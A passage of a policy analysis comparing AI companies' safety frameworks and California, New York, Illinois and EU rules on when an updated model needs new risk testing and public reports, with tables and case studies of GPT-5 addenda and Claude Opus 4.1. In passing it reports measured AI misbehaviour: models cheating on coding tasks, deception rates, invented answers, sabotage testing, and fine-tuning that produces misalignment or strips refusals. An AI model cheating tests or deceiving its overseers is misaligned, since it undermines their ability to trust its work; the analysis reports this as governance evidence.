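Both events involved models that were not available to the public, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already allows the company to evaluate a model during development, at a point it chooses, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models addresses the same problem, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier than those it has analysed.

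### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the laws of California and the EU. It applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on compute thresholds. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on any legal threshold, would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

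The new framework also covers smaller disasters, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model change could therefore matter under the newer framework but not under the older one.

OpenAI records its assessment of each covered model in a "Model Report". For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risks. Its examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The framework does not define "materially", so it adds no new test of when a model has changed enough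 to require an update.

Under the framework, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for a planned release makes sense if a new report is about to replace the old one, but people may keep using the older model long after its successor appears. OpenAI also does not say what happens if the launch is delayed.

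OpenAI also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations for when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Much like Anthropic's old preliminary assessments, these could show with little effort whether an update needs a full assessment. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

### When a trigger leads to publication

A company can meet every rule about testing without having to publish anything. The table compares the frameworks on both points.

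| Framework | What counts as enough change | Compared with | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Anthropic; its Responsible Scaling Officer could order more tests | Summaries of related capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model; cards for "significant new models" |
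| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | "Significantly more capable", or significantly greater risk for internal models | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Anthropic; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports | An analysis of the model, plus a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not anything has changed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold; for updates, "unexpectedly significant" gains | Risks that existing Safeguards Reports address | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Results for "major deployments" only |
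| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Capabilities or risks "materially" changed | The model as last reported | OpenAI | Details in a system card or other report at launch; no stated duty to publish an updated Model Report |

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must evaluate every covered deployment but promises to release results only for "major deployments", a term it does not define. An incremental update that improves unexpectedly is covered, so OpenAI must test it, but OpenAI could consider the update too minor to be a major deployment and withhold the results. For a major deployment, OpenAI has to disclose what it tested, the results in each of the three fields and its reasons for deploying the model, though it may redact or summarise.

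Under version 2.2, Anthropic could publish report summaries for a new model without running new tests. It had to release summaries of related reports whenever it deployed a model, but a model below the fourfold threshold needed no new comprehensive assessment. The related report could therefore be about an older model. Readers can check this if the company makes clear which model it tested.

Google also separates testing from reporting. Its framework covers testing, while Google promised only one detailed technical report per model family. A later model in the family, such as the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, could therefore need new tests but not a new technical report.

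Anthropic's current policy links change to publication most strongly, because the company must publish an analysis when a model meets the standard. The Risk Report schedule also limits how long a wrong decision can stay hidden. Even if Anthropic decides that a public model is not significantly more capable, it must include the model in the next Risk Report if the model is available on the date the report covers.

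### K-Code under each framework

K-Code, the hypothetical coding model from the introduction, shows how much the wording matters. Its developer released it in May, four months after publishing a full system card for K, the model it was built from.

Under Anthropic's version 2.2, at most four months of improvements would have accumulated, so the developer would need a comprehensive assessment only if K-Code's test results reached the fourfold threshold. As with K2, whether they did could depend on how much weight the developer gives to coding.

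Under version 3.4, the developer must decide whether K-Code is "significantly more capable" than K and the other models in its published analyses. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a large gain in one field is enough. If the developer decides it isn't, it won't have to analyze K-Code until the next Risk Report.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the developer could say that K-Code's improvement was expected, since the extra training was meant to improve its programming. It would still have to evaluate K-Code if the model had plausibly reached the High threshold for cyberattacks and K's Safeguards Report did not address that risk. Strong programming skill makes this quite likely, although writing software and breaking into it are different skills.

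OpenAI's newer framework fits K-Code best because it lists a material change in capabilities through further post-training as an example of a change that can require an updated Model Report. But the example applies only to models covered by the EU's AI Act, and the developer would have to update the report only if the change undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk. Customers might never see the updated report.

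### Undefined adjectives

The companies' rules depend on words such as "significantly", "materially" and "major", which two honest employees could apply differently to the same model. Precedents give outsiders some idea of how companies apply these words. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.6 as clearly exceeding Opus 4.5, since it wrote the promised sabotage report. Opus 4.6 scores 6 points higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. Sonnet 4.6 is harder to classify because it scores only 3.8 points higher than Opus 4.5. The index is only a rough guide because it measures general ability, and a model could improve at sabotage without improving much overall.

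A number is more precise, but it still requires judgment. The fourfold rule depended on weights and a scaling trend that Anthropic had to choose. The company also had trouble with a numerical threshold for AI research, which in version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI systems as a whole would improve twice as fast, or only that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. In July 2026 it revised the threshold again and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, an outsider who knew Anthropic's test results and weights could have checked a result under the fourfold rule, which isn't possible with a standard like "significantly more capable".

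### Testing to find out whether to test

A developer cannot know how much a model has improved without testing it, so any rule based on capability requires some testing before it can apply. Anthropic's two stages were a practical solution because automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model, but they may miss an ability that only experts or a laboratory study would find.

The Preparedness Framework leaves a larger gap. OpenAI promises to run its scalable evaluations on covered models, but whether an update is covered depends partly on how capable it is. OpenAI can usually make a reasonable guess at that, because it measures ordinary skills before most launches. It knew, for example, that GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o at fixing software. An improvement of that size could have prompted a closer look at the model's hacking ability, whether or not it counted as a frontier model,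 but the framework doesn't specify which results on ordinary tests should prompt one.

OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users later find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software. A model that was safely below a threshold at launch could cross it a year later with no change to its weights. Anthropic's old six-month condition addressed this directly, while OpenAI promises to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed".

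### The company as judge

In all these frameworks, the company that wants to release a model decides whether the model has changed enough to need new tests. It has reasons to decide against new tests, since testing takes time and a bad result may delay the launch. If it decides against them, outsiders usually never learn that it considered the question.

Both companies have some internal checks. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions about safeguards, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Anthropic must share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected violations anonymously. Employees are well placed to notice if a company calls a major upgrade minor, but they may hesitate to object just before a launch.

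Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the reports, can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. That reviewer could easily confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, but would probably not question a decision that a model was not significantly more capable.

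*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the Risk Reports improve transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### Why companies keep discretion

Anthropic and OpenAI give several reasons for not committing to exact rules. One is that a strict timetable can make tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. A team with a fixed deadline may skip the slow work of finding out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

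Another reason is that testing methods change quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because the most accurate ones changed so often, and it has found fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". Both companies call their frameworks living documents, as OpenAI has done since its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone.

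OpenAI also says that advances in reasoning models let it produce better models more often and with less additional training, so it wants automated tests it can run at each launch, backed by occasional deeper studies. Anthropic similarly suggests that a developer's report could cover a broad category of models in one analysis. If a company releases five models that differ mainly in price and speed, five separate studies of bioweapons risk would probably repeat most findings.

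These are good reasons for letting a company choose its tests and group similar models. They are weaker reasons for leaving the standard undefined, and they don't justify keeping the company's decisions private. OpenAI already documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally. Publishing a short explanation of why an update did not need new tests would take little time and would not restrict how the company tests the next model.

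Critics disagree about whether Anthropic was right to make its policy more flexible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says flexibility is the new version's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it will not follow. But it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

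## How laws define a new or substantially modified model

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had already written theirs voluntarily. The law also requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. New York and Illinois have adopted the same phrase. The EU's rules on updates depend mainly on whether the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks still hold.

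### An undefined phrase in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "new" or "substantially modified". It does not specify whether "substantially" refers to the amount of training, the model's abilities or its risks. The omission matters most for updates, because a developer might train a model much further and barely change what it can do, or fine-tune it briefly and make it far more likely to help with a crime.

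One hint is the rule for counting a model's training compute, which includes later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material modifications too, so a company would struggle to argue that post-training can never produce a modified model. But the passage is about counting compute, so even an hour of fine-tuning adds to the total, though hardly anyone would call the result a substantially modified model.

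California requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each large developer therefore writes its own test and must publish it.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The two can differ, so a change too small to need an analysis under the voluntary policy could still need a report under the law. OpenAI's equivalent of the Frontier Compliance Framework is its Frontier Governance Framework.

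Read literally, the word "enough" also suggests that a model can be substantially modified but not enough to need a report. The clause that creates the reporting duty, however, covers every substantially modified version. This is probably loose drafting, but a developer could cite the word "enough" to defend a high threshold for reporting, and the state could cite the reporting clause to challenge it.

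### What an updated model's report must contain

SB 53 requires the same information in a report on a substantially modified model as in a report on a new one. An addendum describing the differences would also have to include the other required items, though most of those take a line each.

The risk summaries for a modified model could contain little new evidence. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, but the law does not require it to run new ones for an update. If the framework calls for new tests only after a very large improvement, the developer could publish a report on a modified model that relies on the original model's results. The framework therefore affects both whether a report is due and how much new evidence the report contains.

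Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have to publish the basic report for modified models too, if their models exceed the compute threshold. But they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders have no written test to hold them to. The law's section on civil penalties also mentions only large developers.

### What officials and lawyers have said

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" in September 2025. It wrote that the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It repeated the clause about substantially modified models without suggesting how a company should apply it.

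An earlier version of the law let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. That power might have helped, but lawmakers removed it. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is not required to review "substantially modified", although it could presumably raise the problem anyway.

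The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out a similar gap in the rules on changing a framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define that phrase. The two gaps can combine if a company raises its threshold for reporting on updates, because it would have to decide for itself whether the change was material. Even if it decided it was, the public might not see the new threshold for up to 30 days after the company adopted it.

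Leaving the phrase open is reasonable in some respects, but it conflicts with the Legislature's own findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A test that each company writes for itself is not standardized, so two developers could make the same change to similar models and only one might owe a report. The case for leaving it open is that any definition lawmakers wrote in 2025 might have fitted the next generation of models badly, and that companies know more than lawmakers about how their models change. Requiring companies to publish their tests also lets outsiders compare them and criticise weak ones.

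### Enforcing a company's own test

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had lowered the maximum from $10 million. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

A large developer that releases a modified model without a report may break the law in two separate ways, by failing to publish a required document and by failing to follow its own framework. Any test the developer publishes in that framework is therefore legally binding on it, unlike tests in the voluntary frameworks of 2023 and 2024.

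This gives a company a reason to write a vague test. Suppose one developer promises a report whenever a model's score on a named set of hacking challenges rises by ten points, and another promises a report after "meaningful" changes in risk. If both release an update that gains twelve points without a report, the Attorney General can easily show that the first developer broke its promise, but would have to prove that the second developer's update changed risk in a "meaningful" way. Lawmakers could have avoided this by requiring measurable criteria.

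The Attorney General could also argue that a company's test is too lenient. The reporting duty applies to substantially modified models, and the statute does not limit it to those the developer considers substantially modified. Courts must also interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The company would reply that the Legislature told it to devise the test. That reply is strong if the test is reasonable. But a test that excluded nearly every update would leave the words "substantially modified" with almost no effect, and courts generally avoid reading statutes that way.

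Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special protections against misaligned behaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted it, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Although the complaint concerned safeguards rather than modified models, a dispute over whether a company should have reported on an update would probably also depend on how ambiguous wording is interpreted.

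### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, bringing the law closer to California's SB 53. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the reporting duty in almost the same words as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a developer's framework must also cover when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

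New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law. The office could presumably define "substantially modified" or give examples of updates that do and do not count. It could also require companies to use measurable criteria. California gave no agency a similar power over its reporting duty.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's phrase. Like California's law, it doesn't define the phrase and leaves the test to the developer's framework. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare a modified model's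 results with the original's.

Illinois appears to require large developers to report on substantially modified models a year before they must explain how they identify such models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties concerning frameworks and audits begin a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no separate date, so it apparently applies from the earlier one. The gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires an explanation from developers of the same size.

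| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Apparently 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish their own test for updates | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Does the law give an agency a role in clarifying the phrase? | No specific role | A new office can make rules | An agency can recommend changes to the law |

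From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit each year, which gives an outsider a chance to check their decisions about updates. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, must examine whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and describe any material deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

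An auditor could check whether the company applied its own test to every update from the past year. Outsiders cannot do this for the voluntary frameworks. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the test is adequate, so a company could receive a favourable audit by correctly applying a very lenient test.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to create a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. So if New York defines "substantially modified", large companies may find it simplest to use that definition everywhere, although it would not bind courts in California or Illinois.

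### California's training-data law

An earlier California law, AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to the summary at the start of SB 53, they must do this before they make a system or a "substantial modification" of one publicly available to Californians. The duty began on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53's reporting duty.

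AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. The definition includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

This test is still imprecise, because people can disagree about whether a change in performance is material. But it settles two questions that SB 53 leaves open. The developer has to consider what the system does and how well, however much compute the update used, and cannot argue that an update is exempt merely because the underlying model is the same. GPT-4.1 was so much better than GPT-4o at fixing software that it would almost certainly have met this definition even if OpenAI had released it as an update to GPT-4o.

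A court might use AB 2013 to help interpret SB 53. The same legislature passed both laws within about a year, they use nearly the same phrase, and the summary of SB 53 mentions the earlier law. But lawmakers had already defined the phrase in AB 2013, and in SB 53 they chose to have developers explain their own tests instead. AB 2013 also has no compute threshold, and it asks for information about data, which is usually easier to update than an assessment of catastrophic risk. Applied to SB 53, its definition might require risk reports too often. The decision to leave the test to developers seems to outweigh the similarities, so a court would probably treat AB 2013 as a useful comparison at most.

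Companies can still adopt the AB 2013 wording voluntarily. For example, a company's framework could require a new transparency report after any post-training that materially changes a model's performance in hacking, biology or autonomous work. This rule would be narrower than AB 2013, since it would ignore improvements in translation or poetry, and much clearer than "substantially modified" alone.

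Anthropic's proposal for a federal law also uses the undefined phrase. It would require companies to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". Updating an existing card keeps everything about a model in one place, but readers may not be able to tell which results belong to which version of the model unless the company also keeps earlier versions of the card and lists its changes.

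### When the EU counts a changed model as new

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a change to a model differently depending on who makes it.

Under the AI Act, a model normally remains the same model when its original developer changes it. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the developer later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, before or after it goes on the market. This includes repeated fine-tuning.

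Under the Act, the developer must still keep its technical documentation up to date after launch and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue assessing and reducing that risk. The rule mostly means that the developer does not have to treat each change as a new model that needs a new set of documents.

A different rule applies if an outside company modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model and releasing the result. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties as a provider cover only its modification, so it can add to the original documentation without rewriting it.

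DeepSeek-V3 shows how high this threshold is. Its training used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 1.1 × 10^24. Suppose a company fine-tunes the whole model on one billion tokens of legal documents. The formula for estimating pretraining compute also works for this kind of training:

6 × (37 × 10^9 parameters) × (1 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 operations

That is less than 0.01 percent of the original compute. To pass the one-third threshold, the company would need to train on nearly five trillion tokens, a third of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. Very few companies that adapt other people's models train on this scale, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at first.

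Outside companies often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for the three named models.

| Original model | Original training compute | Compute above which an outside company becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
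| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| A model with systemic risk, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Another general-purpose model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The substitute can be much stricter than the main test. A company that knew Grok 4's compute could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 operations to modify it before becoming a provider, while one that couldn't estimate it would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, about a fiftieth as much. This at least removes the advantage of not knowing the figure, although it may seem unfair to a company whose supplier keeps it secret.

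In its April 2025 consultation draft, the Commission proposed a far lower, fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the compute it then used to identify a general-purpose model. A company fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 would have reached that threshold with about 15 billion tokens, whereas the final guidelines allow almost five trillion. The draft would probably have made many ordinary businesses providers. The final guidelines exempt nearly everyone who modifies a model, including these businesses, from becoming a provider.

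The one-third test is weak on safety because a small amount of training can make a model much less safe. Researchers made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers by fine-tuning it on insecure code, which took a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the model. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model would also take far less than one third of its training compute. The Commission calls the test only indicative, so it could still decide that a modification below the threshold significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But a company planning such a modification would have little reason to expect that.

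### Updates under the EU Code of Practice

Since the EU normally regards a developer's own updates as part of the same model, the important question is when the developer must revise its risk documentation. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, sets out when companies that sign it must do so. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

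Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory assesses its risks and explains in a Model Report why it considers them acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts the same standard. The Code's examples of what could trigger an update include further post-training, new uses, new tools, more computation per answer, serious incidents, near misses, and evidence that the earlier tests were less reliable than the company thought.

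The Code therefore covers some cases that SB 53 probably does not. If a company gives a model access to a web browser and a payment system, the model's weights stay the same, so it may not count as a "modified version" under SB 53. Under the Code, the new tools could still undermine the company's reasons for thinking the model safe. The same is true if outsiders discover that a model can do something its developer's tests missed.

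If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires updating the report, it must complete a full risk assessment and the update before offering the changed model to customers. In other cases, it has a reasonable time to do so after learning of the problem. This is sensible because a company can't plan when an incident will happen.

The Code also requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. The exceptions are almost the same as in OpenAI's framework, but the one for unchanged models applies only if a model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have all stayed the same. The six-month interval limits how long a company can treat a series of small updates to its best models as immaterial.

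Another exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model", normally one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause a catastrophe. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. A cheaper and slightly less capable version of a flagship model would often qualify.

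If a model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory does not have to use independent outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report. This is a more careful version of Johannes Heidecke's argument about GPT-4.1. Under the Code, a less capable model may need less documentation, but the developer must check its safeguards and behaviour as well as its capability rank.

Companies can write one framework for both legal systems. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53, and has a separate section on Model Report updates. A company following this approach could use the Code's list of examples as its test for "substantially modified" in California, which would define the phrase in much more detail than the statute does.

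### One update under the American and European rules

Suppose the developer of K, the hypothetical flagship from the introduction, trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has well over $500 million in revenue, sells K in California and the EU, and has signed the Code. In June, five months after launch, the developer uses another 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to make K better at long programming tasks. K keeps its name, but it now solves 30 percent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 18 percent.

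In California, whether K needs a new report depends on the developer's framework. If the framework promises a report only when a model reaches a new danger threshold, and K has not reached one, the developer will conclude that no report is due. If the framework uses the wording of AB 2013, a report is due by the day of release. In either case, AB 2013 itself would almost certainly require new documentation about the training data. The public could therefore learn what data went into the update without learning how the update affects hacking.

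In the EU, the updated K is still the same model. The extra training used 40 percent of the original compute, but the one-third test applies only to outside companies. If another company had independently done the same training on K, it would probably have become the provider of a modified model.

Under the Code, the developer then reviews its Model Report. Suppose it had told the AI Office that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable because K solved fewer than a quarter of the challenges. The update undermines that justification, so the developer must complete a full assessment before release. If its justification had instead allowed for scores of up to 50 percent, it could release the update without revising the report first. It would still have to send the AI Office an updated report by July, because K is among its most capable models and has changed, unless one of the Code's other exceptions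 applied.

| Rule | Has the developer a duty to document the June update? | Who receives the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, with a framework that counts only new danger thresholds | No, unless a court rejects the test | Nobody |
| SB 53, with a framework that uses AB 2013's wording | Yes, by release | The public |
| AB 2013 | Yes, on training data only | The public |
| EU Code, justification undermined | Yes, before release | The AI Office |
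| EU Code, justification intact | Yes, at the next six-monthly update | The AI Office |

The European rules are more likely to make the developer reassess K's risks, but customers may see little of that assessment. A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive details. California's report is public from the start. Regulators in Brussels could therefore already have a report on K while a customer in California is still waiting for one that the developer does not think it has to publish.

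## Incremental updates and new snapshots

US state laws largely let developers decide when an updated model needs a report, and developers document updates in different ways. A developer may publish a new card, write an addendum to an old one, edit the old card, mention the update only in its release notes, or publish nothing.

| Documentation | Example | What the developer retested | What it carried over |
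|---|---|---|---|
| New card | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Everyday safety and all three fields of dangerous capability | Safeguards for biology, from the GPT-5 card |
| Addendum | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Forbidden content, jailbreaks and image input, with details; hacking and AI research, with conclusions only | Most safeguards, and the High rating for biology |
| Edited card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Some hacking tests and child safety | Results on biological weapons, AI research and deception |
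| Release notes only | GPT-4o, April 2025 | No results in the notes | Not stated |
| Nothing | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety results at launch | Not stated |

The title of a document is a poor guide to how much testing is behind it, as OpenAI's documents on the GPT-5 series show.

### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a full system card. The company wrote in the card that it was treating the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry, so it applied extra safeguards.

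The next change was a new snapshot of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, released under the same name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August version with the one launched on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI published the comparison after people had already started using the new snapshot.

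GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November in two versions, Instant for conversation and Thinking for harder problems. OpenAI reran three groups of tests for its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), covering forbidden content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that include images. The addendum has one paragraph on dangerous capabilities. It reports that GPT-5.1 would keep GPT-5's High rating for biology and chemistry, and that tests had indicated no plausible chance of a High rating for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The paragraph includes no scores, so readers could not tell how close the model had come to a High rating in those two areas.

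The document on GPT-5.2 appeared 29 days later and looks at first like another short supplement. Its title is *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI wrote in the introduction that its approach to safety mitigation was "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But this sentence is about safeguards, and OpenAI repeated far more tests than it had for GPT-5.1:

- forbidden content, jailbreaks and image input, as for GPT-5.1
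- prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), factual errors, health advice, deception, compliance with its rules on hacking requests, performance in 14 languages, and bias
- four tests of biological knowledge, three of hacking and four of AI research, with scores

Two outside organisations also tested GPT-5.2 Thinking. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking, and Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage.

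These tests found changes that nobody could have inferred from GPT-5.1. In one, OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed, to see whether the model would invent an answer. When the instructions demanded a strict answer format, GPT-5.1 Thinking did so 34.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8 percent. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the new model following format instructions more strictly. In a sample of real traffic, by contrast, deception fell from 7.7 to 1.6 percent. GPT-5.2 Instant also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, scoring 0.878 compared with 0.976. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grading errors and accepted the rest as a real regression.

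OpenAI returned to full cards in substance with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It resumed using the title "System Card" for its general chat models on 2 March 2026 with the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), although that card too described the safeguards as largely those of the previous model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) followed three days later and included scores in all three fields of dangerous capability. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that OpenAI ran its "full suite" of pre-release safety tests and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

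OpenAI still publishes addenda. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for the 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. It also lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so even a new version number and name do not guarantee a separate card.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's policy did not require a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic stated that the update met neither the condition of a fourfold increase in effective compute nor the six-month condition for new testing. It did not publish an estimate of that increase, so outsiders could check only the six-month condition.

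Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the whole card was optional. The dangerous-capability tests clearly were, but the policy also promised cards for "significant new models", so the card itself was optional only if Opus 4.1 was not significant.

The voluntary tests were narrower than those for Opus 4. Anthropic used only automated tests for dangerous capabilities, skipping expert red-teaming and trials of whether the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It ran its general tests of harmful requests only in English. It also did not ask government partners to test the model before release, arguing that their assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant".

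To look for unexpected changes in behaviour, Anthropic had a copy of Opus 4 conduct 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, based on 290 scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25 percent less often than Opus 4. Most of the other differences were small:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to forbidden requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
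| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Cheating on coding problems that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks, when told not to | 19% | 18% |

The decision to write an addendum looks reasonable given these results, but they don't show whether an expert would have found something the automated tests missed.

The 19 percent figure for Opus 4 corrects the 5 percent that Anthropic originally published. Anthropic discovered the error while preparing the addendum. A reader who compared Opus 4.1 with the original card would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled, when it had barely changed. Retesting the old model alongside the new one therefore improved the evidence on both.

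### Gemini 3.1 Pro

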